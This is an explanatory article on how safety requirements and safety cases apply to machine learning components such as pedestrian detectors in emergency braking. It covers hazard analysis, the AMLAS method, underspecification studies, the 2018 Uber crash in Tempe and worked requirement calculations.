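# Safety requirements and safety cases for machine learning components in safety-critical systems

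## How safety-critical systems are specified and justified

A safety-critical system is one whose failure can kill or injure people, or seriously damage property or the environment. Common examples are aircraft flight controls, anti-lock brakes, radiation therapy machines and the emergency shutdown systems of nuclear reactors. Over several decades, engineers have developed a shared process for building such systems. They write down what the system must do to stay safe, build it to that description, and then explain to an assessor or regulator why it is safe enough to use. Cars, aircraft and medical devices now contain machine learning components, which fit this process badly because their behaviour comes from training on data and nobody writes a full description of it beforehand.

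In this field, a system counts as safe when its risk is below the level that society tolerates in that setting. *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (National Academies, 2025) defines risk as a function of how often harm occurs and how severe it is. The tolerated level differs between an airliner and the same aircraft in military service, and it can be very low. In 2022 the fatality risk on commercial jets was 0.11 per million flights, so a person who flew once a day would, on average, fly for about 25,000 years before a fatal accident.

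A typical learned component is the camera-based pedestrian detector in automatic emergency braking, which stops the car when a person is in its path and the driver has not reacted. Emergency braking is standard on almost all light vehicles in the United States, according to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration's November 2026 announcement, *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*. The agency's preliminary tests of 2025 models found that current systems have trouble avoiding contact at high speed and in low light.

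Carmakers rarely publish how their detectors work, but *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) presents a complete open-source emergency braking system, SMIRK, that runs only in a driving simulator. Its radar detects an object on a collision course, and a neural network then checks the camera image at that spot for a pedestrian. If it finds one and a collision is imminent, the software brakes at full power. SMIRK's operating domain, meaning the places, weather, speeds and users it was designed for, is deliberately narrow and centres on rural roads.

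### From hazard to test

The conventional sequence for software that programmers write line by line, such as ordinary braking software, starts with hazard analysis. A hazard is a state of the system that can lead to harm, such as brakes responding too weakly or coming on by themselves. Analysts take each of the system's functions in turn and ask how it could go wrong by doing too much or too little, or by acting too late or at the wrong moment.

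Analysts then assess the risk of each hazard. In the car industry they rate it on three scales, as *Hazard and Safety Analysis of Automated Transit Bus Applications* (Becker, Nasser and Brewer, 2020) explains. Severity is the harm that could result, exposure is the likelihood that the vehicle is in a situation where the hazard matters, and controllability is how easily the driver or someone else can still avert the harm. Together the ratings determine an integrity level from A, the least stringent, to D, the most stringent. A hazard that falls below the threshold for A needs only ordinary quality management. The ratings can offset each other. For example, city buses meet more pedestrians than cars do, which raises severity and exposure, but a trained bus driver can avert more of the danger. For most of the hazards in the study, buses and cars received about the same level.

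Other industries use similar scales. Aviation grades its functions from E up to A. The general standard for industrial electronics has four levels; traffic lights could plausibly fall at the lowest and fly-by-wire flight controls at the highest. In each industry, the level determines how much work the developer must do. *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (Salay and Czarnecki, 2018) counts 83 software methods in ISO 26262, the car industry's functional safety standard, from coding rules to kinds of test. How strongly the standard recommends each method depends on the integrity level.

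Engineers next turn the hazards into safety requirements, which are testable statements of what a system or component must do to keep a hazard acceptably unlikely. They begin with a few requirements for the whole vehicle and then divide these among its parts. For example, *Functional Safety Assessment of a Generic, Conventional, Hydraulic Braking System* (Becker, Arthur and Brewer, 2018) sets out eight vehicle safety goals and 198 functional requirements for ordinary brakes with anti-lock, traction and stability control. It allocates the functional requirements to components such as the control module, pedal assembly, wheel speed sensors and power supply. Finding out, writing down, checking and managing what a system must do is called requirements engineering.

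The table follows a single hazard through the sequence for ordinary braking software. The figures are invented.

| Step | What it produces |
|---|---|
| Hazard analysis | The car slows less than the driver demands |
| Risk assessment | Deaths are possible, drivers brake on every trip, and they have almost no other way to stop: level D |
| System safety requirement | The car must reach the deceleration that the pedal position commands |
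| Allocation to a component | The control module must bring brake pressure to the commanded value within 150 milliseconds |
| Implementation | A routine that compares measured with commanded pressure and adjusts a valve until the two match |
| Verification | Reviewers read the routine against the requirement; testers command a pressure and time the response |
| Validation | Test drivers brake on dry, wet and icy roads and look for dangers that the requirements missed |

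Engineers draw this sequence as a V. The left arm describes the system in increasing detail, from the whole system down to the smallest unit of software. The code is at the bottom, and the right arm goes back up through tests of the unit, the assembled parts and the finished vehicle. Each level of testing on the right corresponds to a level of description on the left. The V-model emphasizes the early steps because a mistake in the requirements costs far more to fix when engineers find it late in the project.

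Engineers use verification to check that a system meets its requirements, and validation to check that those requirements are the right ones. Braking software could pass every verification test and still be dangerous because nobody had thought to include steep, icy hills in the requirements.

Traceability means recording the links from each hazard through the requirements to the design and the tests. When a test fails, an engineer can trace it back to the hazard that is now without protection. Engineers can also use the links to find which tests they must repeat after a programmer changes a routine.

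### How a neural network learns its task

A neural network is a long calculation with a great many adjustable numbers, its parameters. For a pedestrian detector the input is the brightness and colour of every pixel in a camera image, and the output is a set of boxes around the people in it, each with a confidence score. In supervised learning, the usual method for this task, people first label a large collection of images by drawing the correct boxes by hand. In the notation of Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues (2021), in *Machine Learning in Certified Systems*, a white paper by engineers from Airbus, Renault, Thales and other firms, each training example is a pair: an input xᵢ and its label uᵢ. The network is a function h with parameters θ. Training is a search for parameters that make the average error small:

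(1/n) Σᵢ L(h(xᵢ; θ), uᵢ)

Here n is the number of examples and L is the loss, which grows as the network's answer moves further from the label. A training program changes the parameters slightly in the direction that lowers the average loss, and repeats this many times. Engineers do not choose the final values, and an engineer who inspects them will not find a rule for pedestrians.

To test the result, developers run the network on labelled images that were not used in training and count the pedestrians it missed (false negatives) and the pedestrians it reported where there were none (false positives). The images have to be new because a network can score well on its training set by fitting accidental details of those images (overfitting). Borg and colleagues used one set of images for training, a second for tests during development, and a separate third set for verification, so that the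 verification data could not influence the training. The National Academies committee goes further and wants a separate team to collect the verification data.

### Where the component specification goes missing

The upper steps of the V-model work for a pedestrian detector much as they do for ordinary brakes. Borg and colleagues found two hazards in their analysis of SMIRK. The first is a missed pedestrian, which is very severe, although an attentive driver can still brake. The second is ghost braking, an emergency stop for a pedestrian who is not there, which can also kill and which the driver has practically no chance to counteract. These hazards led to a system requirement that SMIRK must brake if and only if a collision with a pedestrian is imminent.

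The team could also allocate requirements to the network. For example, it must identify pedestrians whenever the radar predicts a collision in less than four seconds, and it must miss no more than 7 per cent of pedestrians within 50 metres, counted per image. At ten images a second, a car on a collision course has about forty chances to detect a pedestrian in those four seconds. The team can test this limit, but it only specifies how often the network may be wrong and does not define the right answer for any given image. A detector that missed every person in a wheelchair would pass if wheelchairs were rare enough in the test data.

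Written specifications stop at the lowest design step when a component has to recognise something like a pedestrian. For ordinary software, this step fixes a unit's inputs, error handling and behaviour in enough detail for a programmer to code it, according to *Practical Solutions for Machine Learning Safety in Autonomous Vehicles* (2019). Salay and Czarnecki ask what such a document would contain for recognising a pedestrian. "An upright figure with two legs" leaves out a crouching child and people whose legs are hidden by parked cars, and each correction creates new exceptions. People seem to learn categories of this kind partly from examples. This difficulty is also the reason for using machine learning here, since a team that could write the rule could also program it.

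The gap affects much of the later work. Salay and Czarnecki estimated how many of the verification and testing methods in ISO 26262 would still apply to a component without a specification, giving highly recommended methods double weight. About half would, even assuming engineers could read and understand the implementation. With a specification but an unreadable implementation, nearly all the testing methods would still apply, but only about a quarter of the verification methods would. A neural network normally lacks both a specification and a readable implementation. The scores depend on Salay and Czarnecki's own judgment of what each method requires.

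A detector can also be dangerous without any fault. Conventional functional safety work deals with malfunctions, such as a dead sensor or a programming error. A network that misses a man in dark clothes at dusk has run exactly as its parameters determine, so it has not malfunctioned, but it did not perform well enough for the scene. The car industry has since added a companion standard for such hazards.

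### The safety case

Many industries gather the results of all these steps into a safety case: a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given setting. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, trace its formal introduction to the British nuclear industry in 1965. They stress that developers should begin the document with the design and keep it up to date until the system goes out of service. A miniature for the pedestrian detector, again with invented figures, could have five lines:

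- Claim: on country roads in dry daylight, the detector misses pedestrians rarely enough for emergency braking to be acceptably safe.
- Argument: the limit on misses follows from the hazard analysis, the detector stays within it on images it has never met, and those images are typical of the roads in question.
- Evidence: the hazard analysis, with the calculation that leads to a limit of 7 per cent.
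- Evidence: a verification report with a miss rate of 4 per cent within 50 metres.
- Evidence: a survey that compares the verification images with traffic and light on real country roads.

The second line matters most. A miss rate of 4 per cent supports the claim only if the limit was right and the images were typical, and a reader can challenge either assumption because the author has stated it. Feakins and colleagues criticise a published example safety case for an advanced AI system that links the evidence directly to the claim, with no argument in between. Real safety cases are much longer than five lines, and building a full argument takes specialised skill. The safety case for SMIRK's detector draws on 34 items, including requirements, data sets, logs and test results, and covers only one function in one simulator.

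### Three disputes

Engineers disagree about whether a learned component can have a specification. The National Academies committee describes training examples as taking the place of the written functional specification. Salay and Czarnecki reject this substitution because a training set covers only the collected cases, while a specification also covers inputs not yet encountered. They favour partial specifications, which set written conditions for the component's behaviour without giving the correct output for every input. For example, a condition could require the component to give the same result for an image and a slightly darker copy of it.

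Even when the requirements are agreed, it may not be possible to show that a network meets them. According to the National Academies committee, methods of mathematical proof do not scale to large networks, so verification has to rely on testing. The tests depend on assumptions that nobody can check before the product is in use, above all that the data vary in every way that matters on the road. One response is to rely less on the network and more on the system around it. SMIRK, for example, has a run-time monitor, which operates alongside the network and rejects camera input unlike anything in the training data.

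The remaining dispute is over who should judge whether a system is safe, and how. Practice differs between industries, as Delseny and colleagues describe. A railway supplier must put its safety case before an independent assessor. Aviation authorities recognise detailed industry standards for the development process as a way to meet their objectives. Cars must conform to national and international rules before sale, but carmakers adopt ISO 26262 voluntarily. The American rule on emergency braking, which NHTSA issued in 2024, sets fixed performance requirements, which a carmaker can meet without explaining how its detector came to recognise pedestrians. According to the National Law Review's *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127*, cars must detect pedestrians in daylight and in darkness and brake for them at up to 45 miles per hour.

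## The view that training data can stand in for a specification

Most machine learning teams start from a collection of labelled examples and a score to improve. They write down little about what the component must do, because they expect it to learn this from the examples. Many practitioners think this is sensible. Their reasons are strong for products where an occasional mistake does little harm, but weaker for a component that can kill someone through a rare mistake.

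### Why the neglect looked reasonable

Teams turn to machine learning when nobody can write the rules for a task, such as recognising a pedestrian. The textbook *Machine Learning in Production* (Kästner, 2025) compares software that computes a taxpayer's deductions with software that transcribes recordings. A description of the tax software can cite the part of the tax code that determines the answer. A programmer can describe the purpose of the transcription software in one line, but that line does not determine when a transcript is good enough. In *RE for AI*, Berry (2021) recalls that AI specialists shrugged when asked how to write a specification that could be used to decide whether a system performs its task correctly.

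Kästner adds that complete specifications are rare in ordinary software too, and engineers routinely work from vague descriptions or none. Engineers also have long experience of building safe systems from unreliable parts, and a learned component may be just another such part. The comparison is fair for most commercial software but less so for safety-critical software, where engineers write detailed safety requirements even for conventional car brakes.

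In research, the task is usually already defined. Researchers compete to raise their scores on a benchmark, which is a public set of labelled examples with a fixed scoring rule. In *Engineering problems in machine learning systems*, Kuwajima, Yasuoka and Nakae (2019) observe that most machine learning research takes the test data as given. According to Kästner, courses also often give students a dataset and a clearly defined task. Students can finish their training without having to ask who chose the examples or what is missing from them.

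Commercial teams have a further reason to delay writing a specification. A conventional supplier agrees one with the customer at the start, and the customer checks the finished product against it, but a machine learning team cannot promise a level of accuracy before it has trained a model. Vogelsang and Borg (2019), in *Requirements Engineering for Machine Learning*, cite a survey by Ishikawa and Yoshioka in which developers named requirements engineering as their most difficult activity, largely for this reason. *Developing AI Products Part 3*, an article from the teaching company DeepLearning.AI, accepts that product specifications will change as experiments show what is possible, but still recommends a clear target for each important subset of the data.

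The best argument for relying on data is that it has worked. Earlier pedestrian detectors used features that engineers designed by hand, such as summaries of edge directions in each part of an image. Neural networks, which learn features from examples, have largely replaced these methods. They have also become less fragile as they have grown and trained on more data. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, tested two image classifiers on photographs with severe artificial motion blur. The smaller one labelled 10 per cent of them correctly. The larger one, which had first trained on a much bigger collection of images, labelled 51.5 per cent correctly, an improvement that did not depend on a written requirement about blur.

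### What studies of practitioners found

Vogelsang and Borg interviewed four data scientists for about an hour each. Two worked in research, one in the mobility industry and one in finance. The interviewees wanted some requirements. The mobility specialist, who had more than 20 years of experience, said that a project needs clear requirements and above all a specified evaluation metric. The same person said of specifying requirements for the data, "You could try, but it won't help."

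Choosing a metric can be difficult. One interviewee described a dataset in which 10 per cent of the records contain errors, so a program that never reports an error is 90 per cent accurate but useless. The mobility specialist said that customers do not understand such measures. Vogelsang and Borg concluded that data scientists were making most of the important decisions, including how to select data and measure success, although these decisions depend on knowledge of the business and its users.

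Four interviews are too few to show how common these attitudes were, and none of the interviewees described work on safety-critical systems. Later, broader studies found a similar division of labour. *Status Quo and Problems of Requirements Engineering for Machine Learning* (2023), an international survey of practitioners, found that project leaders and data scientists do most of the requirements work. They most often document requirements in interactive notebooks, files that combine code, results and comments. Notebooks record experiments well, but an assessor would struggle to find a component's requirements in them. Practitioners also reported unclear goals and trouble managing customers' expectations.

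Nahar, Zhou and colleagues interviewed 45 practitioners from 28 organisations about collaboration between software engineers and data scientists. *Requirements Engineering for Machine Learning-Based AI Systems* (Martins, Campos and colleagues, 2025) lists that study among several in which practitioners found requirements the hardest phase of a machine learning project.

Researchers have responded with a growing number of papers. In *How Mature is Requirements Engineering for AI-based Systems?* (2024), Umm-e-Habiba, Haug and colleagues searched for work published between 2010 and July 2023 with both "requirements" and an AI term in the title. They found 795 different papers and kept 93, then reached 126 by following references. Most of the methods in these papers help teams gather and analyse requirements, but writing the specification remained one of the most frequently reported difficulties.

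Martins and colleagues combined nine earlier reviews and concluded that machine learning research has not neglected requirements engineering. But they noted that work joining the two fields mostly applies machine learning to requirements tasks, such as sorting or prioritising the requirements for ordinary software. Shahbeigi and Hawkins (2025), in *Specifying Safety Requirements for Machine Learning Components in Autonomous Systems*, describe the literature in the same way and add that most research on requirements for learned components ignores the larger system around them. A tool that sorts the requirements for a brake controller does not help anyone decide what a pedestrian detector must do, so there has been less progress than the number of papers suggests. *From Failure to Alignment A Requirements Engineering Framework for Machine Learning*, a conference paper from August 2026, argued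 that the field still needs a systematic process for reasoning about requirements for learned components.

### Data as the specification

Kuwajima and colleagues tried to turn the informal reliance on data into an engineering method. They treat the test data as the requirements specification and the training data as the design specification. The test data define what the component must achieve, and developers then choose training data to meet those requirements.

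Kuwajima and colleagues want developers to describe the operating environment first and then collect test data to match. In their example, 40 per cent of the test data come from fine days, 30 per cent from fine nights, 20 per cent from rainy days and 10 per cent from rainy nights. Each condition has its own target. The network must recognise 90 per cent of pedestrians by day and 85 per cent at night, when recognising vehicles takes priority. Developers normally collect one pool of images and divide it into a training set and a test set. If the pool contains no rain, neither does the test set, so a good score does not measure how the network performs in wet weather.

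Someone has to write those percentages down before anyone collects an image. The most careful version of the argument therefore starts with a written specification of the conditions and the required performance, and uses data for what words cannot capture, such as the appearance of a pedestrian. Even the data depends on human judgment, because annotators do not always agree on what counts as a pedestrian.

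A test set also supports a narrower promise than most written requirements do. In the notation of D'Amour and colleagues, the quantity that a test score estimates is

R(f) = E[ℓ(f(X), Y)]

Here f is the trained model, X is an input such as an image, Y is the correct answer and ℓ is the loss for a wrong one. E is the average over a distribution P, the whole population of situations from which the examples come. A low R(f) means that the model should perform well on average on future images from the same population. It does not mean that the model will perform well on images from other populations, or on any particular kind of image within this one.

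Sometimes the data describe the wrong task. D'Amour and colleagues cite a network for diagnosing skin lesions that relied heavily on ink marks, which doctors had drawn around lesions they already thought cancerous. The marks made the diagnoses easier to predict in the collected images, but they would be missing in a clinic where the network was part of the diagnosis. One of Vogelsang and Borg's interviewees had seen a similar problem with business records. The staff who entered the records knew that managers also used them to monitor staff, so they wrote what the incentive scheme rewarded, and the resulting model performed well in development but was useless afterwards.

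Test data also become less reliable with reuse. Kästner warns that each time developers evaluate a model, change it and evaluate it again on the same images, the score becomes less trustworthy, because they gradually select models that happen to suit those images. A written requirement, such as a maximum braking distance, remains just as meaningful however often a team checks it.

### Equal scores, different behaviour

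Even a representative test set can leave important behaviour unspecified. D'Amour and colleagues call a training procedure underspecified when it can produce many different models with practically the same test score. Arbitrary details of training, such as the random seed, then determine which model the developers get. The seed is a number that fixes the training program's random choices, including the network's starting parameters.

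To measure the effect, the team trained 50 copies of a standard image classifier, ResNet-50, with the same data and program, changing only the seed. They also completed the training of a larger model, BiT, 30 times with different random starting values, after it had already been trained on a much bigger collection. They then compared the copies on ordinary photographs, on photographs with severe artificial damage, and on a separate set showing familiar objects in unusual settings. The table gives the average accuracy in per cent, with the standard deviation between copies in brackets.

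| Test photographs | ResNet-50 | BiT |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 75.9 (0.1) | 86.2 (0.1) |
| Severe pixelation | 19.7 (2.4) | 55.5 (0.8) |
| Severe change of contrast | 9.1 (0.8) | 46.2 (1.9) |
| Severe motion blur | 10.0 (0.7) | 51.5 (0.8) |
| Severe change of brightness | 60.7 (0.3) | 72.3 (0.2) |
| Unusual settings | 25.9 (0.2) | 52.0 (0.5) |

The copies performed almost identically on ordinary photographs, but the ResNet-50 copies varied about twenty times as much on pixelated ones. A copy's score on ordinary photographs did little to predict its performance on damaged images. More data and a larger network raised accuracy in every row, which supports those who trust data. But the copies of the larger model still differed from one another, and under changed contrast they differed more than the copies of the smaller model did.

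Unlike the problem with the ink marks, these differences arose because the training data were compatible with several ways of recognising an object, and the test score could not distinguish between them. If a misleading pattern in the data were the whole problem, every copy should have learned it and failed in the same way.

The team found the same effect in medical models. They trained ten copies of a network that detects diabetic eye disease and tested them on images from a type of camera absent from the training data. Accuracy varied more between copies on those images than on the standard test set. Ten copies of a skin-condition classifier also seemed to differ in how well they performed for patients with one skin type, although the team treats that result as exploratory.

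None of these models was a pedestrian detector, and the artificial damage was set at its highest level, so the size of the differences may not carry over to a modern car. The differences were also small in some rows, such as brightness. But the mechanism is general, so a developer who chooses between two detectors by their miss rate in dry daylight has no reason to expect them to perform equally in rain.

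D'Amour and colleagues conclude that developers should test for any required behaviour that the ordinary score does not guarantee. Their results suggest that developers can require such behaviour without lowering the score. Someone must first decide which behaviours to require, and Kästner's lecture *Model Quality 2* describes the resulting list as a partial specification.

### Rare and dangerous cases

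A detector can also fail badly in the conditions it was trained for, if the failure is confined to rare cases. Suppose a test set contains 10,000 pedestrians, ten of whom are lying in the road after a fall. One detector misses all ten and 390 other people. A second detector finds all ten but misses 400 others. Both have a miss rate of 4 per cent, so a developer cannot tell them apart by the score alone. Training has the same weakness, since cases this rare carry only a thousandth of the weight in the average loss. Kästner gives a medical example in which a network misses one rare form of cancer every time but loses almost no reported accuracy. If the form is rare enough, the test set may contain no cases of it.

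This is a central problem for safety because dangerous events are usually rare. The University of York's guidance on learned components, AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems), argues that these are the events the data leave unspecified. It therefore tells developers to state the component's safety requirements explicitly. In March 2018, an Uber test vehicle struck and killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. Shahbeigi and Hawkins, who work at York, count this among the accidents that resulted from missing or misunderstood safety requirements, though a single crash is weak evidence for a general claim.

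Collecting more data, as supporters of the data-driven approach can propose, would give the network more rare examples to learn from but would not increase their influence on the score. Ten times as much ordinary driving would yield about a hundred people lying in the road instead of ten, but they would make up the same share of the average. One of Vogelsang and Borg's interviewees said that many cases of a disease reveal a lot about it, while a single case is no help. Vogelsang and Borg concluded that data requirements should focus more on the diversity of examples than on their number.

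Developers can also search for rare scenes, stage them with actors or dummies, or give them extra weight in training. These measures can work well, but the team must first decide that detecting people lying in the road matters, and how many of them the detector may miss. That decision has to come from the hazard analysis rather than from the images, and it is a safety requirement even if nobody records it as one.

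### Training as a way of writing requirements

Kästner has suggested that training a model resembles requirements engineering more than programming. In a conventional project, a requirements engineer listens to stakeholders and writes down rules, which a programmer implements, whereas in a machine learning project, training produces the rules. The software that runs the network usually does its calculations correctly, so a missed pedestrian is rarely a programming error. El-Soufi and Fleischmann's course slides, *SE4AI Requirements and Risks* (2020), similarly treat the model as a specification, so when a correct implementation gives a wrong result, the team may have the wrong model.

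If a trained network is treated as the specification, developers should then ask a validation question about it, which is whether its rules are the right ones for the road. Kästner's lecture compares choosing representative test data to checking, in requirements work, that engineers have heard from a representative range of stakeholders. By that comparison, developing a detector only from images of adults on summer afternoons would be like designing a product after interviewing only one kind of customer.

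The analogy gives data scientists a good reason to borrow methods from requirements engineers, but it does not make a trained network an adequate specification. People can read a requirements document and object to a sentence in it. They can do much the same with the simple questions that make up a small decision tree, but not with the parameters of a large neural network. A model that serves as its own specification also can never violate it, because whatever the model does is correct by definition. An assessor needs a separate standard to find the model's mistakes. SMIRK's developers had such a standard in their written limit on missed pedestrians, which they could apply to any network they trained.

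## The view that safety requirements must be written for the learned component

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test vehicle struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car, a modified Volvo, was driving itself, with an operator behind the wheel to take over in an emergency. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the last seconds from the car's records. The radar detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact, when she was about 107 metres ahead. At 44 miles per hour, the car needed less than half that distance to stop, but it was still travelling at 39 miles per hour when it hit her.

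The NTSB's timeline largely supports Shahbeigi and Hawkins's view that the crash was a requirements failure. Uber's software sorted each object into one of four classes (vehicle, pedestrian, bicyclist or unknown) and predicted its path from its class and earlier positions. It switched several times between classifying the woman as a vehicle, unknown and a bicyclist, but never classified her as a pedestrian. Each time it switched, it discarded her earlier positions, so it could not calculate that she was walking steadily towards the car's lane.

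The software recognised an emergency only 1.2 seconds before impact, with a little over 20 metres left. Uber had capped automatic braking at 7 metres per second squared, and at that rate the car could no longer stop in time. Uber had designed the software to hold back hard braking for one second to avoid reacting to false alarms. If a collision was still unavoidable after that, the software would sound an alert and slow the car gradually, and Uber relied on the operator to intervene.

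A requirement for detection range would not have prevented the crash, because the car detected the woman early enough to meet any reasonable one. Uber lacked requirements for what the software did after detection, such as expecting people to cross anywhere and keeping an object's position history when its class changed. Uber had reason to think of these cases. Its cars had driven the route about 50,000 times, and its operators had reported people crossing away from crosswalks.

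Uber made both changes after the crash and stopped suppressing emergency braking. According to the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, Uber then replayed the recorded sensor data through the revised software. The software classified the woman correctly at about 88 metres and would have begun braking more than four seconds before the original time of impact. Uber ran this simulation itself, and the revised software contained other improvements, so the result does not isolate the effect of the missing requirements.

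The NTSB gives the probable cause of the crash as the operator's failure to watch the road because she was streaming a television show on her phone, and lists Uber's inadequate risk assessment as a contributing factor. It does not describe the crash as a requirements failure. Several of the missing requirements also concerned path prediction and braking rather than object classification. The crash therefore supports deriving a component's requirements from the hazards of the whole vehicle more than it supports writing them for the component alone.

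### The six stages of AMLAS

The York method, AMLAS, starts from the whole system in this way. Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021), in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, divide the work into six stages:

1. Scoping: the team decides which of the system's safety requirements the learned component must help to meet, given its role and the operating domain.
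2. Requirements: the team translates these into measurable statements about the model's output.
3. Data: the team writes requirements for the data and collects separate sets for development, internal testing and verification.
4. Learning: developers train candidate models, record their decisions in a log, and choose a model using the internal test data.
5. Verification: the team checks the chosen model on data that the developers have not used.
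6. Deployment: engineers install the model and check that the complete system still meets its safety requirements.

Each stage also produces one part of the component's safety case. If the team finds a problem at any stage, it can return to an earlier one. For example, if a model fails verification in fog, the team may collect new data or revise the requirement.

The requirements stage begins with a statement that does not mention machine learning. In one example, the component must identify pedestrians on or near a crossing, in their correct position, when the car is 50 metres away. A neural network produces boxes in an image, so the team must define "correct position" in terms of those boxes before anyone can test it. Hawkins and colleagues suggest that no box may be more than 10 per cent larger in any dimension than the smallest box that contains the whole pedestrian.

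The team must then write at least two kinds of requirement. Performance requirements set limits on measured results, such as locating a feature within 5 pixels of its true position. Robustness requirements define the conditions under which the model must stay within those limits, such as a defined range of lighting or any pose of the person. Both apply only to outputs that affect safety and should reflect how dangerous each mistake is. For example, misreading a 40 mph sign as 30 mph is less dangerous than misreading it as 70 mph.

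Teams can base the acceptable level of risk on an existing system, industry standards, or the judgment of people who know the setting well. They can relax the component's requirements if another sensor or a human backs it up, but they have to account for the human's limits, including the tendency to trust automation too much.

The wording of a requirement needs as much care as the number in it. Another example in the guidance requires the component to identify the presence of any person in a defined area "with an accuracy of at least 0.93". If this means finding 93 per cent of the people, it matches SMIRK's limit of 7 per cent misses. But accuracy usually means the share of all answers that are correct, so a detector that never reported anyone could pass if few enough of the test images contained a person.

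Finally, the team has to validate the requirements. Experts can review them, or the team can simulate a system that meets them and observe the outcome. For instance, the team could give a simulated detector the position of every pedestrian and program it to miss 7 per cent of them. The result would depend on how the misses were distributed, because scattered misses do less harm than several in a row.

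Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems*, work through an example with stop signs. They derive three requirements from the number of signs a careful and competent driver might miss in 1,000 miles, the number a car would pass in that distance, the frame rate and the braking distance. The component must detect a stop sign in 95 per cent of the frames in which one is within 80 metres, report a nonexistent sign in fewer than 1 per cent of frames, and place each sign within 1.2 metres of its true position.

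For the model, Paterson and colleagues replace all three requirements with a single threshold of 0.90 for mean average precision. This standard score combines missed objects, false detections and badly placed boxes. It is convenient for developers, but a model can offset missed signs with fewer false detections. The 2021 guidance itself warned against relying on a single measure. Paterson and colleagues accept that a team must show that any model above the threshold also meets the original three requirements. Showing this may be harder than testing the three directly.

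### Deriving requirements for the pedestrian detector

The same reasoning works for emergency braking. Suppose a car travels at 50 km/h, or 13.9 metres per second, on a dry road. It takes 0.5 seconds to apply the brakes after the decision to stop, and then slows at 7 metres per second squared. With speed v, delay t and deceleration a, the stopping distance is

d = vt + v²/(2a) = 13.9 × 0.5 + 13.9²/(2 × 7) ≈ 7 + 14 = 21 m

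The software should not brake hard because of a single image, so we assume it examines five frames and brakes if at least three show a pedestrian. At ten frames per second this takes another half second, in which the car travels 7 metres. Detection must therefore begin while the pedestrian is still about 28 metres away. If it begins half a second late, the car will still be travelling at about 35 km/h when it reaches the pedestrian.

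This distance applies only to the stated speed and road. On a wet road where the car slows at 5 metres per second squared, detection must begin by about 33 metres. The American rule requires braking for pedestrians at speeds up to 45 miles per hour, and at that speed on a dry road, detection must begin by about 49 metres.

The miss rate needs a similar calculation. The system fails if the detector misses the person in at least three of the five frames. If it misses each frame with probability p = 0.07, and a miss in one frame makes a miss in the next no more likely, the probability of failure is

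10p³(1 − p)² + 5p⁴(1 − p) + p⁵ ≈ 0.003

or about 0.3 per cent. But frames a tenth of a second apart are almost the same picture, with the same dark coat against the same background. If the detector always misses either all five frames or none, the system fails in 7 per cent of approaches, more than twenty times as often. A test that counts misses per image cannot distinguish these two detectors.

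A real detector will fall somewhere between them, and even a little correlation between frames raises the failure rate. Suppose that in only one approach in ten the detector gets either every frame right or every frame wrong, and that in the rest its misses are independent. The failure rate is then about 1 per cent, three times the figure for independent misses. The team therefore needs a separate requirement that limits runs of misses, and testers must check it on video sequences instead of single images.

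Position errors also affect the range. Suppose the camera is 1.3 metres above a flat road, and an object one metre wide spans 36 pixels at a distance of 28 metres. A sideways error of 5 pixels is then 14 centimetres. If the software judges distance from the point where a person's feet meet the road, a vertical error of 5 pixels can make someone at 28 metres appear to be at 31 metres, and the car will brake too late. The team should therefore set the limit in metres and then convert it to pixels. An allowance of 2 metres in distance corresponds to about 3 pixels here and extends the required range to 30 metres.

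The detector must also avoid causing ghost braking. If errors were independent, the stop-sign limit of 1 per cent false detections per frame would allow three false detections within five frames about once every five hours of driving, which is far too often for an emergency stop. A limit of 0.1 per cent would make this a thousand times rarer, but false detections are probably correlated too, since a poster of a person stays in view for many frames.

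The table gives the resulting requirements for 50 km/h on a dry road. It assumes that the hazard analysis allows the system to fail in at most 1 per cent of approaches, which is an invented figure.

| Property | Requirement | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Range | Detect pedestrians in the car's path from 30 m | 21 m to stop, 7 m to observe five frames, 2 m for position error |
| Miss rate | Miss a pedestrian in at most 7 per cent of frames | Keeps failures at about 0.3 per cent if misses are independent |
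| Runs of misses | Miss three or more of five successive frames in at most 1 per cent of approaches | Covers correlated misses |
| Position error | Estimate distance to within 2 m | Prevents late braking |
| False detections | Report an absent pedestrian in at most 0.1 per cent of frames | Makes ghost braking rare |

An engineer can trace each row to one of the two hazards, a missed pedestrian or ghost braking. If the carmaker later fits weaker brakes or a slower camera, the engineer can see which numbers to recalculate. A set of labelled images does not contain this information.

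### Partial specifications

None of these requirements defines a pedestrian, and Salay and Czarnecki want engineers to write down as much of that definition as they can. The team should first ask whether it needs machine learning, they argue. It can fully specify "detect obstacles within 10 metres" and program it using radar or laser sensors, so it should do that without machine learning. Since "detect all pedestrians within 10 metres" cannot be fully specified, the team should write the strongest partial specification it can, along with requirements for the data.

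One kind of partial specification uses sufficient and necessary conditions. For a classifier that decides whether an image contains a pedestrian, a sufficient condition guarantees the answer yes. For example, a standing object with a properly connected head, torso, two arms and two legs is almost certainly a pedestrian. A necessary condition must hold whenever the answer is yes, such as the object being less than eight feet tall. The network still has to learn the cases in between, including a person in a wheelchair or one half hidden by a parked car.

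Another kind is an invariant, a change to the input that must not change the answer. If g is a change such as adding snow to the picture or moving the person slightly to the right, the condition is

F(g(I)) = F(I) for every image I

When a detector draws boxes around objects, the boxes should sometimes change with the image. If a person in the image moves to the right, the box around them should move by the same amount. Salay and Czarnecki call this an equivariant.

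Developers can use such conditions to generate test images or to penalise violations during training. Software in the vehicle could also check them during driving and, for example, reject a detection of a pedestrian twelve feet tall.

The sufficient condition defines a pedestrian in terms of legs and torsos, which are just as hard to define in pixels. Salay and Czarnecki call this the grounding problem. They suggest describing the body with a jointed wire frame that a program can fit to an image, although such models also learn partly from examples. Invariants largely avoid the problem, because a tester only has to compare two outputs, without defining a pedestrian.

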